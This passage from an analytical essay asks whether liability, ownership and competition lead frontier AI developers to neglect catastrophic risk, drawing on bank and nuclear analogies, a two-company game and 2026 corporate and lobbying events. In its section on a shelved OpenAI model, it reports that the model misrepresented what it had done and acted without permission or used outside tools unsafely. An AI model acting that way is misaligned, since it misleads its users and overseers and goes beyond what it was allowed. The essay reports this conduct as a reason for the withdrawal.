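Ownership seems to matter most when the people in charge can keep the profits from taking risks. The failed bank that Esty studied paid its shareholders before it collapsed, while a mutual's managers had little to gain from the same strategy. Since 1987 American law has allowed mutual savings banks to become hybrids, which sell a minority of their shares to outside investors. Balla and colleagues counted 67 of them as of 2006. The typical hybrid had grown faster and lent more to developers than the typical mutual, though less than the typical shareholder-owned bank. Only one hybrid failed in the crisis.

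Frontier developers are more like the shareholder-owned banks, because their investors, founders and staff keep the gains. OpenAI, with its foundation, and Anthropic, with its trust, slightly resemble the hybrids. But the hybrids' depositors kept a majority of the shares, whereas the foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI and the trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits.

A need for outside capital also weakens cautious owners. Mutual savings banks traditionally grew only by saving their profits, and foundation-owned companies are often reluctant to sell shares that would dilute the foundation's control. *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision* (Almazan, Swem and colleagues, 2025) found that American companies that needed more outside capital were more likely to go public, and that they invested and borrowed more afterward. Cautious owners may therefore survive mainly in businesses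 that can pay for their own growth.

Frontier AI development still depends on outside money. OpenAI spends far more than it takes in, and even Google, which has a large and profitable business besides AI, planned to raise outside money for computing. A developer that refused outside money might be careful and still do little to reduce the overall danger, because its rivals would build the most capable models.

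The nuclear example suggests that profit-seeking owners can also be made careful by ensuring that dangerous conduct interrupts their income. An AI developer already loses sales if its model stops working or leaks customers' data, but it can keep selling its products after a dangerous internal test that nobody outside the company hears about. Congress has not given any agency the power over AI developers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors, which includes regular inspections and the authority to shut down an unsafe plant.

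A regulator's power to stop a company's sales could have a large effect. A 30-day stop would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about $5.5 billion at its third-quarter rate, more than 5,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's law on frontier developers. The threat would work only if inspectors could recognize dangerous conduct before it caused a disaster, which is harder with a new AI model than with a reactor whose design they have known for decades.

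It would also leave a conflict between safety and revenue that nuclear owners seldom face, since good maintenance keeps a reactor earning money, while testing a model before release delays revenue. A regulator could reduce the disadvantage to careful developers by requiring every developer to run the same tests. A developer that had already fallen far behind would still be hard to deter from taking risks, as would the owner of a nuclear plant about to close.

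## Whether the incentives show in what AI companies do

If a developer's owners would bear little of the harm from a disaster, we would expect the company to release models sooner, pause less often and spend less on preventing rare disasters than would be best for everyone. We would also expect it to lobby against laws that would make it pay more. The concepts covered so far lead to somewhat different predictions about what developers will do, and so does competition, the main rival explanation.

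| Influence | What a developer would do |
|---|---|
| Limited liability | Prevent accidents that threaten its own value, neglect harm beyond that, and resist new liability |
| Lack of insurance | Ask the government to cap or cover the largest losses |
| Investors who need enormous successes | Accept precautions that protect the product, but resist those that let a rival get ahead |
| Nonprofit or trust control | Accept costly delays, with less reason to resist liability |
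| Competition | Delay only if the delay is cheap or rivals delay too, and support rules that bind everyone |

### Why competition may matter more than assets

Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main reason the largest developers might be careless, because they care about future profits as well as the money they have now. Many of their leaders also believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will shape humanity's future.

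That belief encourages a race. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, so they expected an enormous market. OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2024 than it earned in revenue. A startup that grows too slowly can lose its backers, and its managers probably worry more about that than about a disaster that may never happen.

Competition encourages some kinds of safety work, such as making chatbots invent fewer facts, because it wins customers. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and rivals can copy much of the basic research it requires. Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority.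 This suggests that the field neglects safety, but limited liability could also explain that neglect.

AI developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle. A shared reputation can therefore lead companies to hide problems as well as fix them. Each company can also leave its rivals to pay for protecting that reputation.

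Trout's last explanation is overconfidence. The developer that builds the most powerful system fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

### Two companies that would both rather wait

Suppose two developers, each worth $1 trillion, must decide whether to train a more powerful model now or wait for better safeguards. If only one starts now, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that destroys both companies. If both start now, the chance is 2.5%. A company that starts while its rival waits takes $15 billion of business from that rival. The table compares each company's average result with what it would get if both waited.

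| | B waits | B starts now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: $0; B: $0 | A: −$35 billion; B: −$5 billion |
| A starts now | A: −$5 billion; B: −$35 billion | A: −$25 billion; B: −$25 billion |

A does better by waiting if it is sure that B will wait, but by starting if it expects B to start, because most of the danger will then exist anyway and A would lose business by waiting. Both companies would prefer that neither started, but A will wait only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will too.

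A promise might therefore be enough if each company can check that the other is keeping it. But if the head start were worth more than $20 billion, each company would start regardless of what the other did, and they would need a binding rule to stop them.

The example also supports Trout's view that putting another $20 billion at stake would make little difference. That would raise the average cost of starting by at most $500 million, far less than the $15 billion of business in dispute. But if each company stood to lose more than $3 trillion in a disaster, it would wait even if its rival didn't. The race is dangerous partly because outsiders would bear most of the harm, so competition and limited liability overlap as explanations.

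### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

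Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason much like the one in the two-company example: if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The company kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

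When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed an unhelpful political climate and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company said that it had met its existing safety standard at reasonable cost, but that later standards might be impossible to meet alone.

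Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word and now expected it to do "nothing that would much interfere with business plans." The decision fits the explanation that competition forced it, but it also fits the simpler explanation that owners dislike promises that cost them money. In either case, a company has an obvious reason to blame its rivals.

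Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one careful developer could leave the most advanced work to careless ones. But it does not justify weakening every promise, since a developer could still commit to precautions that reduce the danger from its own models without losing much of its lead. Anthropic replaced the pause with published safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and with regular reports on its models' risks. Those reports might help outsiders judge the company, but they do not require it to pause.

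### Calls for everyone to slow down

Pressure for a collective slowdown grew in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow development (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley Escalates Warnings About Existential Risks of AI*). In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives."

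Days later, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could make AI's risks worse through "a race to the bottom." Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably.

If these leaders meant it, they may be like the two companies that would each wait if the other did. But agreeing with an essay doesn't commit them to anything. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. The company in front can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, although that doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea.

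Anthropic's prospectus was more cautious than the essay. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that the company would not slow its work unless the rest of the industry did too, and thinks it played down Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, so it may understate how much the company would sacrifice, just as an essay for the public may overstate it.

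### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes acted without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) also reports that the model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so by not releasing it OpenAI gave up something customers would have wanted.

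Those customers would also have disliked a model that misled them or exceeded its instructions. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models a week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Shelving one model therefore cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell.

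Outsiders can learn only a little about a company's motives from a decision that also makes commercial sense. Suppose a developer that puts safety first would shelve such a model 90% of the time, and one that cares only about profit would do so 60% of the time (both figures are invented). An observer who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind should, after the cancellation, raise the chance that it puts safety first from 50% to 60%.

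The case also provides little evidence of how much control the OpenAI Foundation has. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release, but the Journal attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. A better test would be a case in which managers wanted to sell a model and the committee blocked it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic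 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Anthropic moved skilled staff without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and in doing so gave up work that would have helped it compete. This is better evidence of restraint than a promise. The company went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus.

But the delay was short and did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling. Some of the precautions, such as security against theft, also protect shareholders. Outsiders cannot easily check when training would otherwise have started, or whether the staff will stay in their new jobs once the delay ends.

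Anthropic may gain from being known for caution. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice after those recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic. This could spread good practices through the industry. But if caution helps with hiring and publicity, a company that cared only about those would sometimes behave just as a conscientious one would.

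Amodei says in his essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A developer that believes this may accept a delay of weeks but refuse one long enough to lose the race, as the competition explanation predicts.

### Lobbying over who pays

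Lobbying shows more directly how developers regard liability, because they have to support or oppose particular rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it.

Anthropic first asked legislators to remove the bill's penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm and to rely instead on liability after a catastrophe. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

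Anthropic's preference would have left companies freer to experiment with safety measures. It would also have relied on penalties imposed after harm, which insolvency weakens most, whereas a company could be fined for a missing safeguard while it still has the money to pay.

In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for certain mass harms. Fortune (2026) reports that these include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill would also protect developers when AI helped someone create or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

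The shield applies only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and has published safety and transparency reports, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). PPC Land reports that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill would also waive the safety-protocol requirement for a new model if the developer did not reasonably expect its abilities or risks to differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

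The bill would largely shield developers from liability for ordinary carelessness once the harm becomes severe. A developer that negligently caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion could owe nothing. Liability would therefore give a developer no reason to keep a large accident from becoming larger. Publishing safety reports has some value, but a developer could do so and still fail to take an affordable precaution.

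OpenAI's support for the liability shield suggests that it worries about liability, since a company has little reason to seek protection from lawsuits it does not fear. The shield would be most valuable for disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the company is worth. In a much larger disaster, insolvency would already protect the owners from most of the bill.

Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Limited liability alone does not easily explain this opposition, because the bill would have shielded Anthropic too. Anthropic may have been sincerely concerned for victims, wanted to look more responsible than OpenAI, or both.

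Anthropic's proposals in Washington were less demanding than its public warnings might suggest. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had pitched to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

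The draft would also override some state AI laws and let developers pay the independent evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release, and sees Anthropic's business interests behind it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible but said after the criticism that it would revise the bill.

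In his November essay, Amodei proposed stronger federal rules, including mandatory testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. None of his five principles is about who should pay for harm. Rules that bind every developer would ease the competitive problem in the two-company example but would not by themselves compensate anyone.

### Comparing the companies

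OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, but it opposed SB 1047, as Google and Meta did. If nonprofit control made a company more willing to accept liability, OpenAI should have been friendlier to the bill than ordinary companies were. Musk supported the bill even though xAI had already given up its public benefit status. He may have sincerely feared AI, but as a competitor he also had an interest in seeing OpenAI regulated.

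A comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is also hard to interpret. Both have unusual legal structures and both have recently held back a model, yet they took opposite sides on the Illinois shield. Their founders' beliefs, their customers and their positions in the race could explain the difference as easily as their legal structures could.

Nobody can separate these causes because there are only a handful of companies, and they watch and copy each other. In the Texas oil study, Boomhower could compare thousands of operators that had to buy bonds at different times. No similar change has affected some frontier developers but not others. Their most important decisions may also never become public. Outsiders heard about GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because OpenAI canceled a planned launch.

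Evaluators with employee-level access could reveal more of these decisions. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei wants the law to require them at other developers. The most informative cases would be precautions that cost a company a lot of money, brought it no publicity, and did not depend on its rivals doing the same.
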